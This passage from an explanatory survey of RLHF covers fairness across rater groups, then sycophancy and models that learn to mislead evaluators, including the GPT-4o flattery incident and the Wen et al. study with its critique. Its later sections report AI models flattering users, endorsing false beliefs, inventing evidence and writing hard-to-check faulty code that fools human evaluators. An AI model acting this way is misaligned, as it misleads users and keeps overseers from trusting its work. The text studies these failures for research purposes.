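MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward from that group's judgements alone. If a group supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has 100 examples. Statistical error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so the error would be about ten times larger than with all 10,000. Training may then optimise the language model for a poor estimate of what the group wants.

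Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small, old model, to write film reviews for two artificial groups. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's scores came close to the majority's only once the minority's share reached about 20%. That threshold comes from one task, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

SharedRep-RLHF assumes that groups care about many of the same things but weigh them differently. A shared layer learns K features from everyone's comparisons, and each group has its own K weights, which turn the features into a reward. A minority's data then only need to determine its weights. The paper's error bound depends on the size of the whole dataset and is the same for every group. This can't hold for very small groups, because a group with no comparisons would get the same guarantee even though there would be no data from which to learn its weights.

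In a second task, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered school math problems. The majority mostly valued brevity, and the minority mostly valued guiding questions. The next table shows the minority's win rate against a model trained on the true rewards, where 50% would mean matching that model.

| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
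| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The largest gain, 20 percentage points, came in mathematics with a 5% minority. Much of it came from MaxMin-RLHF's unusually bad result there, far below its result with a 1% minority. Mukherjee and colleagues say that their method dominates on win rate in mathematics, but MaxMin-RLHF did better with minorities of 15% and 20%. Sharing features seems to help a very small group but hinder one that has enough data of its own. The table leaves out the majority's results, so it can't show whether the majority did worse as the minority gained.

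### Reweighting groups within DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, protect the worst-off group without fitting reward models. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimization.) It calculates the DPO loss separately for each group and minimises the largest. Each time training draws a comparison from group g, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by

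exp(η · loss · N/N_g),

where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and scales the DPO update by the group's weight and by N/N_g. Groups that the model fits badly therefore gain influence, and groups with little data aren't penalised for their size.

A DPO loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the arbitrary constants cancel. But a group's loss can be high because its members disagree, even when the model serves the group well. If a group splits 70/30 on every question, its loss can't fall below 0.61, while a group that splits 95/5 can reach 0.20. Training would keep giving weight to the divided group even after the model had learned its preferences perfectly.

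The method also adds the group's name or number to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. This avoids much of the conflict in the drinks example, but it requires knowing which group each user belongs to.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the approach on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used a variant with a squared loss, which is less prone to extreme probabilities. It improved accuracy for the country where the model did worst and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. However, the researchers treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random other option as the rejected one, so the training taught the model to favour the majority within each country. They also note that the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that concentrating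 on the worst group may lower average performance.

### What DPO can't recover without knowing who rated what

Shirali and colleagues pursue the highest average reward instead, and ask what a developer must record to find it. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved that anonymous comparisons aren't enough, and Shirali and colleagues give a simple reason. If indifferent people replaced 99% of any population, and the remaining 1% felt 100 times as strongly as before, the average rewards would stay the same, but nearly all the comparisons would become coin tosses.

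Knowing that the same person made two of the judgements already helps. Suppose coffee wins half of its comparisons with tea. If everyone is indifferent, a person asked twice would pick coffee both times in 25% of cases. If half the people always want coffee and half always want tea, the figure is 50%. From linked judgements, a model can estimate such probabilities even for pairs that nobody rated twice, and from them the variance in people's reward differences. The corrected version of DPO then predicts

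P(y₂ preferred to y₁) ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where d is the average difference in reward, V is its variance across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. In a small simulation with three types of people, DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version moved towards the answers with the highest average reward.

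If every type of person judges every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous choice favours y₂ with probability σ of the *sum* of the types' reward differences, which is the average difference multiplied by the number of types. In the drinks example, one rater from each group would agree about coffee and tea only 0.9% of the time. Tea would win 73% of those comparisons, which correctly gives it a lead of 0.5 in average reward, but the developer would discard the other 99.1% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this general kind that gives the right answer must discard every disagreement.

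Shirali and colleagues tested the new loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. It raised reward models' agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they resampled the simulated raters' choices until all three types agreed, so the test did not measure the effect of discarding data. Using real raters would be much more expensive. They suggest it would be more practical to train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, use the average to relabel the dataset, and then run DPO.

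In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) also separate people's preferences while learning the reward. In a controlled test, their method, preference-aware RLHF, raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The test data had no noise, so the test shows that averaging alone can cause unfairness, but not how well the method would work with real raters.

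### A reward for each person

Personalisation removes the need for one compromise. A personalised reward model scores an answer as r(x,y,z), where z is a short list of numbers that describes a user's tastes. In variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a network reads a few of a user's past comparisons and outputs a distribution q over possible values of z. Training maximises

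E_q[log P(the user's choices | z)] − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z)).

The first part favours descriptions that explain the user's choices. The second, a KL divergence, keeps them close to a common starting distribution p(z), so that a few choices don't produce an extreme guess. It is separate from the penalty on the language model, which developers can still apply when they train the model to answer according to z. PAL, a related method from 2024, describes each person as a blend of a few typical sets of preferences, so people can belong partly to several groups.

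A personalised system can serve a minority user without changing anyone else's answers, but it first has to learn that the user belongs to the minority. Suppose 10% of users want religious comfort when they are grieving, and choose a religious answer over a secular one 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 20% of the time. After one religious choice, the chance that a user belongs to the minority is 31%. It reaches 64% after two and 88% after three. The system will therefore treat most minority users like the majority at first.

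The same calculation shows a risk to privacy, because three choices between answers about grief are enough to infer a person's religion with some confidence, even though the person never stated it. Similar inferences could reveal an illness or a political view just as easily, and they could harm people if they leaked or if the company used them for another purpose. Members of small groups are especially exposed because their unusual preferences make them easier to identify.

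A personalised reward can also confirm a user's prejudices. In a shared reward model, other raters' objections lower the score of an answer that repeats an ethnic stereotype. A reward fitted to a user who consistently prefers such answers will score them higher. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared several personalisation methods and found that they could make models less safe. Shirali and colleagues note that a shared model may be preferable where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A developer could personalise tone, length and religious outlook while holding facts and safety rules fixed, but would have to decide what belongs in each category.

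### Who counts as a group?

The experiments mostly don't test whether an algorithm can find the groups that need protection, because the researchers created the groups themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues told their algorithm to find two groups among simulated raters, each of whom followed one of two opposite instructions. Real raters might divide more sharply over the length of answers than over religion. An algorithm looking for two groups would then separate raters who like long answers from those who like short ones, and a small religious minority would be split between them. The method also puts each rater in exactly one group, even if that person sides with different people on different subjects.

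Developers could use demographic categories instead, but these are rough guides to what people want. Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within the groups they studied. Combining categories to capture people who belong to several groups soon leaves too few people in each combination. Two genders, four age bands, five religions and three levels of education make 120 groups, so dividing PRISM's 1,500 participants evenly would put about 12 people in each.

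More groups also make a worst-off rule less reliable. If two groups are equally well off, the lower of their estimated rewards will be about 0.6 standard errors too low on average. With 120 equally well-off groups, the lowest estimate will be about 2.6 standard errors too low, so training may respond to measurement error rather than real differences between groups. A faction can also manipulate the rule by getting itself recognised as a separate group, which gives it influence out of proportion to its size.

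In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to preserve minority views without using fixed demographic groups. They convert raters' judgements of a pair of answers into a strength of preference between 0 and 1, and train with DPO towards that value instead of a definite winner. They want the model to treat the two answers about equally when raters disagree strongly. But their calculation starts by estimating a consensus that gives outlying raters no weight. If four raters strongly prefer one answer and a fifth strongly prefers the other, the fifth has no influence on the consensus. The method then orders raters by how close they are to that consensus before combining their judgements.

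None of these experiments used a language model with more than 8 billion parameters, and none had members of a real minority judge the result. They relied on GPT-4, automatic scores or survey questions instead. Larger models may be better at satisfying several groups with one answer, or at adapting when a user states a preference. If so, the majority would lose less when a minority is protected, but someone would still have to decide which minorities to protect and how much the majority should give up.

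## Why does training on human approval produce flattery?

People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does but aren't sure. Muscle doesn't turn into fat, but confirming the guess may please the user more than correcting it. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count.

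### The early evidence

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and criticised it more when the user claimed to dislike it. When users replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong guess from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, in Llama 2's case. When a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it as that poet's work, although they could identify the real author if asked.

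Developers had trained all five with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined some of that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and matching the user's beliefs. They then fitted

P(answer A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢ·φᵢ),

where φᵢ is 1 if A shows more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the weight raters give the feature. This simple model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

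No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify small effects. If agreement raised an answer's chance against an equally good rival from 50% to 56%, its score would be 0.24 higher than the rival's. If the two answers started out equally likely, ideal training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would then raise the agreeing answer's probability to 92% and lower the rival's to 8%.

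Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had generated 4,096 endorsements of each misconception and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest.

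Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers written for someone else and couldn't look anything up. The answers weren't flattering them, so the workers' mistakes show that raters can reward sycophancy just because they can't tell which answer is right.

Optimising for approval had mixed effects. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the assistant less likely to adopt users' wrong guesses or repeat their mistakes about poets. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised tuning probably contributed.

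### When does training increase agreement?

Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition. Take a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, and let A(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Ideal training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Let p be the reference model's chance of agreeing, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its other answers. Adding up the new probabilities gives

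P(agree after training) = p·m₁ / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀].

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Shapira and colleagues also write the change as a covariance:

P(agree after training) − p = Cov(A(y), exp(r(x,y)/β)) / Z(x),

calculated over the reference model's own answers. Training increases sycophancy if agreement and exponentiated reward tend to go together in those answers, and reduces it if they tend to go apart.

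Suppose the reference model endorses the myth about muscle 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%. If every endorsement scores 0.3 higher than every correction, raters choose the endorsement 57% of the time. The table also shows the opposite case, where endorsements score 0.3 lower.

| Penalty weight β | Agreement if endorsements score 0.3 higher | Agreement if they score 0.3 lower |
|---|---|---|
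| 10 | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 1.2% |

Training amplifies a slight lean towards agreement in the preference data, just as it enlarges majorities. This can turn a model that usually corrects people into one that usually doesn't. A slight lean the other way nearly eliminates flattery.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), and conclude that a reference model very likely to answer correctly is largely unaffected. That holds when the penalty is strong, but at β = 0.1 the same gap of 0.3 would raise agreement from 1% to 17%.

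The average score of each kind of answer can also mislead. Suppose all corrections score 0. Nine in ten endorsements are pleasant and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. The endorsements then score −0.09 on average, which is worse than the corrections. With a penalty weight β well above 10, training makes agreement slightly rarer. But at β = 0.1 agreement rises from 20% to 93%, because training removes the fawning endorsements and makes the pleasant ones more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in average scores determines whether agreement rises or falls only when optimisation is weak, and developers' usual penalty weights allow much stronger optimisation.

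The gap in score between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user comes from the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer when they compare the two kinds directly. Raters might prefer the agreeing answer because they share the user's belief, or because a supportive answer seems kinder even if they don't share it.

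Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared beliefs matter a lot, people who rate answers to their own prompts, as Anthropic's workers did, should produce more sycophantic models than people who rate answers to someone else's, as OpenAI's contractors mostly did. This would be fairly easy to test by having two groups rate the same answers.

### How often does the reward favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this tendency. They took factual questions and added either a user's belief or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to correct it. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models, which had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

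The three reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40% they gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average score, which is often enough to matter. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

The two instructions probably changed more than the model's verdict. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly or hedge less, and a reward model may score that style higher whatever the answer's content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't control for length or tone. Some of their prompts are also odd ways to test a false belief. In one template the user suggests the *correct* answer, and one question asks for the assistant's favourite colour.

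They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing N has a similar effect to weakening the penalty. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A pattern like this was almost certain to appear, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. The useful finding is that gaps measured on one model's answers carried over to answers from a different model.

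Across all prompts combined, a PPO-trained version of the second model was more sycophantic than the supervised version it started from. This result comes from one pair of models.

### Do people really prefer agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) questioned how much preference data contribute to flattery. They had a language model grade how far answers in three human datasets agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model also judged whether the user's claim was valid, so that the researchers could separate deserved agreement from flattery. In validation tests, the model matched people's judgements about 92% of the time.

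| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps weak and stress that they were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, for example, the gap was over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. They conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people generally reward flattery.

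Bhattacharjee and colleagues' conclusion describes raters fairly, but it is less reassuring about training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. Taken at face value, training at β = 0.1 would turn that 59/41 preference into about 97/3. This overstates the effect of agreement alone, since some of the preference surely reflects other merits of the agreeable answers. But a reward model trained on data where agreement wins mostly on valid claims may still learn that agreement is good in general, as they warn.

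The averages also hide a bad case in Chatbot Arena, where preferred answers were more agreeable by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. That gap was larger than the one for valid factual claims. The gap for the same kind of invalid claims was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which Meta also built, meaning that raters there slightly preferred answers that challenged the user. The datasets differ in their raters, instructions and candidate answers, so nobody yet knows which of these caused the difference.

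*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also disputes the usual explanation and measures sycophancy at successive stages of training. It distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer under pressure, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which it drops a wrong one, often leaving the user better off.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or AI systems, since these needn't inherit raters' biases. But the values an AI judge applies can also lead it to favour sycophantic answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might have this effect, such as empathy and social harmony, then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values than with those that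 suppressed them. This effect is modest, given that they had picked values likely to increase sycophancy. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

### A penalty on agreement

If collecting unbiased judgements is too hard, a developer can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues look for a model that endorses a user's false belief no more often than the reference model did. Because many models meet that condition, including the reference model itself, the researchers choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the result of ordinary RLHF, to keep as much as possible of what the model learned in training.

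The solution is ordinary RLHF with a corrected reward:

r_corrected(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ(x)·A(y), where λ(x) = max(0, β·log(m₁/m₀)).

The penalty λ applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. In the muscle example, where endorsements score 0.3 higher, λ is 0.3 at every value of β. This cancels the advantage, so the trained model agrees 20% of the time, as the reference model did. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change their ranking. Training still favours a clear correction over a muddled one. If corrections already have the advantage, λ is zero.

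Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version that uses a single λ to hold agreement steady on average. They haven't tested either version on a model, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

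Success then depends on detecting agreement. Explicit endorsement is easy to spot, but an answer can also support a false belief by omitting the evidence against it or accepting the question's framing. If the detector misses these forms of agreement, training will favour them, and the model will agree more subtly rather than less often, which would be another case of reward hacking.

The detector also isn't enough, because the developer must know which beliefs are false. A reference work can settle facts about muscle, but if a user thinks their sister owes them an apology, the developer has to decide whether she does before applying the penalty. Penalising all agreement would produce a model that argues with people who are right. The guarantee also only stops training from increasing flattery. If the reference model already flatters users, the corrected model may flatter them just as often.

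### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

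OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

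Shapira and colleagues' condition shows how a modest change of weights could do this. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. If feedback has 10% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.22 lower overall, and training makes it rarer. If feedback has 40% of the weight and both signals stay the same, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training makes it more common.

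OpenAI's checks before release mostly measured the same kind of approval. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but testing whether users like a model can't show whether they like it for a bad reason. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

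OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. Its explanation of the cause is credible but incomplete. The company called it an early assessment, and neither of its statements reports retraining the model without the thumbs-up data to see whether the flattery went away.

### What flattery does to people

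OpenAI withdrew the update because the behaviour was conspicuous. Milder flattery may be harder for users to notice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied flattery in personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others with three kinds of prompt: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

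In one of the Reddit cases, which The Decoder describes, the writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top-voted reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure looks like a relative increase, but their chart shows that it must be in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the chart gives the models' average lead as 48. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at 58%, while 48 points puts them at 87%. The chart labels the Reddit posts in the same way, with an average lead of 51 over a human rate of 0%, and no percentage increase from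 zero could produce that. So on requests for advice the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. (Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, rounded the overall figure to 50%.)

These rates leave out answers that took no explicit side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice counted. The models sided with the user in 87% of the advice answers that took a side, so the share of all their advice answers was smaller. On the harmful acts, they endorsed the user in 47% of the answers that took a side. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts. Even an impartial judge would sometimes disagree with Reddit's readers, though hardly half the time.

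The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit readers had blamed the writer, and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical model for eight turns. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

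| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, taking the initiative or changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

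Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model's competence and integrity more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on such ratings, or chose between models by how often users came back, would select the version that made people less willing to apologise. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it, but neither the label nor a neutral style significantly reduced its influence on their judgement.

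The experiments compared support with criticism and included no neutral reply, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. In the live conversations, nobody knew whether the participant was in the wrong, so some participants may have had good reason to be less willing to apologise. The researchers measured intentions after a single session, so we don't know whether people's relationships suffered. Within those limits the evidence is strong, because the researchers assigned participants at random, registered their analyses in advance and found the same pattern three times.

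### How sycophantic are current models?

Evaluations from late 2026 still find plenty of sycophancy, with large differences between models. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares ten models' replies to people describing conflicts. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most sycophantic, with average scores above 4.30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.6 were generally in between. Many of the models validated users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. Developers have since released newer models, so this ranking may be out of date.

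Part of the remaining problem comes from the information an assistant receives about its user after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts designed to elicit agreement with a particular person. Placing that person's profile directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Including earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different person, while a long stretch of impersonal analysis lowered it slightly. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Personalised assistants could therefore flatter more than the same models do in standard tests, which usually begin with an empty conversation.

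It is hard to say whether flattery is decreasing, because researchers measure different things. A model may keep its arithmetic answers when challenged and still tell all users that they were right to be angry. Even the simplest measure, how often a model changes its answer after a challenge, needs a baseline, because a model may also change its answer when asked again without pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, pairs each challenge with a control conversation that differs only in the user's line.

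The available evidence suggests that flattery is getting worse, though this evidence is second-hand. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more") describes a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

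## Do models learn to mislead or manipulate the people who rate them?

A model can win approval by hiding the faults in its answers, as well as by telling people what they want to hear. If a rater misses an error in a confident answer, they score it as if it were right, and training then makes similar answers more common, even if nobody intended it.

The strength of the incentive depends on how often raters catch mistakes. Suppose they compare a correct answer with a wrong one that reads better. They always choose the correct answer if they spot the error, but if they miss it, they choose the wrong one 80% of the time because of its polish. If they spot a share q of errors, the wrong answer wins (1 − q) × 0.8 of comparisons, which is more than half whenever q is below 37.5%. The table applies the ideal solution to a reference model that gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

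| Errors that raters spot | Wrong answer wins | Wrong answer after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 8.6% | 94% |
| 30% | 56% | 6.3% | 37% |
| 50% | 40% | 3.4% | 0.09% |

With the weaker penalty, the model almost never gives the wrong answer when raters catch half the errors, but it usually does when they catch a fifth of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish learning to mislead people from ordinary reward hacking in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. When a model exploits a quirk of the reward model, as with the summaries ending in "pls halp", anyone who reads the output can see that something is wrong. If the output also fools people, the developer's spot checks won't reveal the problem.

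### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen and colleagues used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for difficult coding problems.

For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. People in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

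The researchers then hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the arguments and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
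|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in wrong answers accepted are in percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong answers about 60% more often. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so its results aren't explained by the trained model failing on different questions. With two options, guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so people who read the arguments in the first row did worse than if they had guessed.

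The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, and faulty ones could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of them, but its mistake was easy to find.

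Several checks support these results. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's answers, and between 71% and 90% of them made more errors on those answers, depending on the task and reward. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it barely beat guessing on this one.

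*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### What the models never read

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as a plan to build on the experiment. Chandna and colleagues reproduced the simulated part of the question-answering result, but their trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The supervised model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B on 88.5% of questions. That led Chandna and colleagues to read the code.

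The training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its usual length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full passages, and it classified 86 to 88% of the cut ones as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. A model that guessed on these and answered the rest perfectly would be right only 56 or 57% of the time, so no reward could have trained it to do much better. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

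Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

They then kept the new model and the reasoning but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing story. Their own test contradicts this, since changing the model or the prompting removed the reward hacking even without the story.

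Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward models. They argued that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, and that the judges in an earlier study didn't have the whole story either. The point about time is fair for people, since a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read and the evaluators had three. But an evaluator could at least look up a quotation, and Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier study had other help. The original paper also doesn't mention that the story was withheld from the reward models.

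The question-answering experiment is therefore close to the worst case, in which the model can't find the correct answer and the reward model can't tell when an answer is false. A developer could create the same conditions by accident, for example by shortening long documents to save memory. But the size of the effect is weak evidence about RLHF in which both models can read the material.

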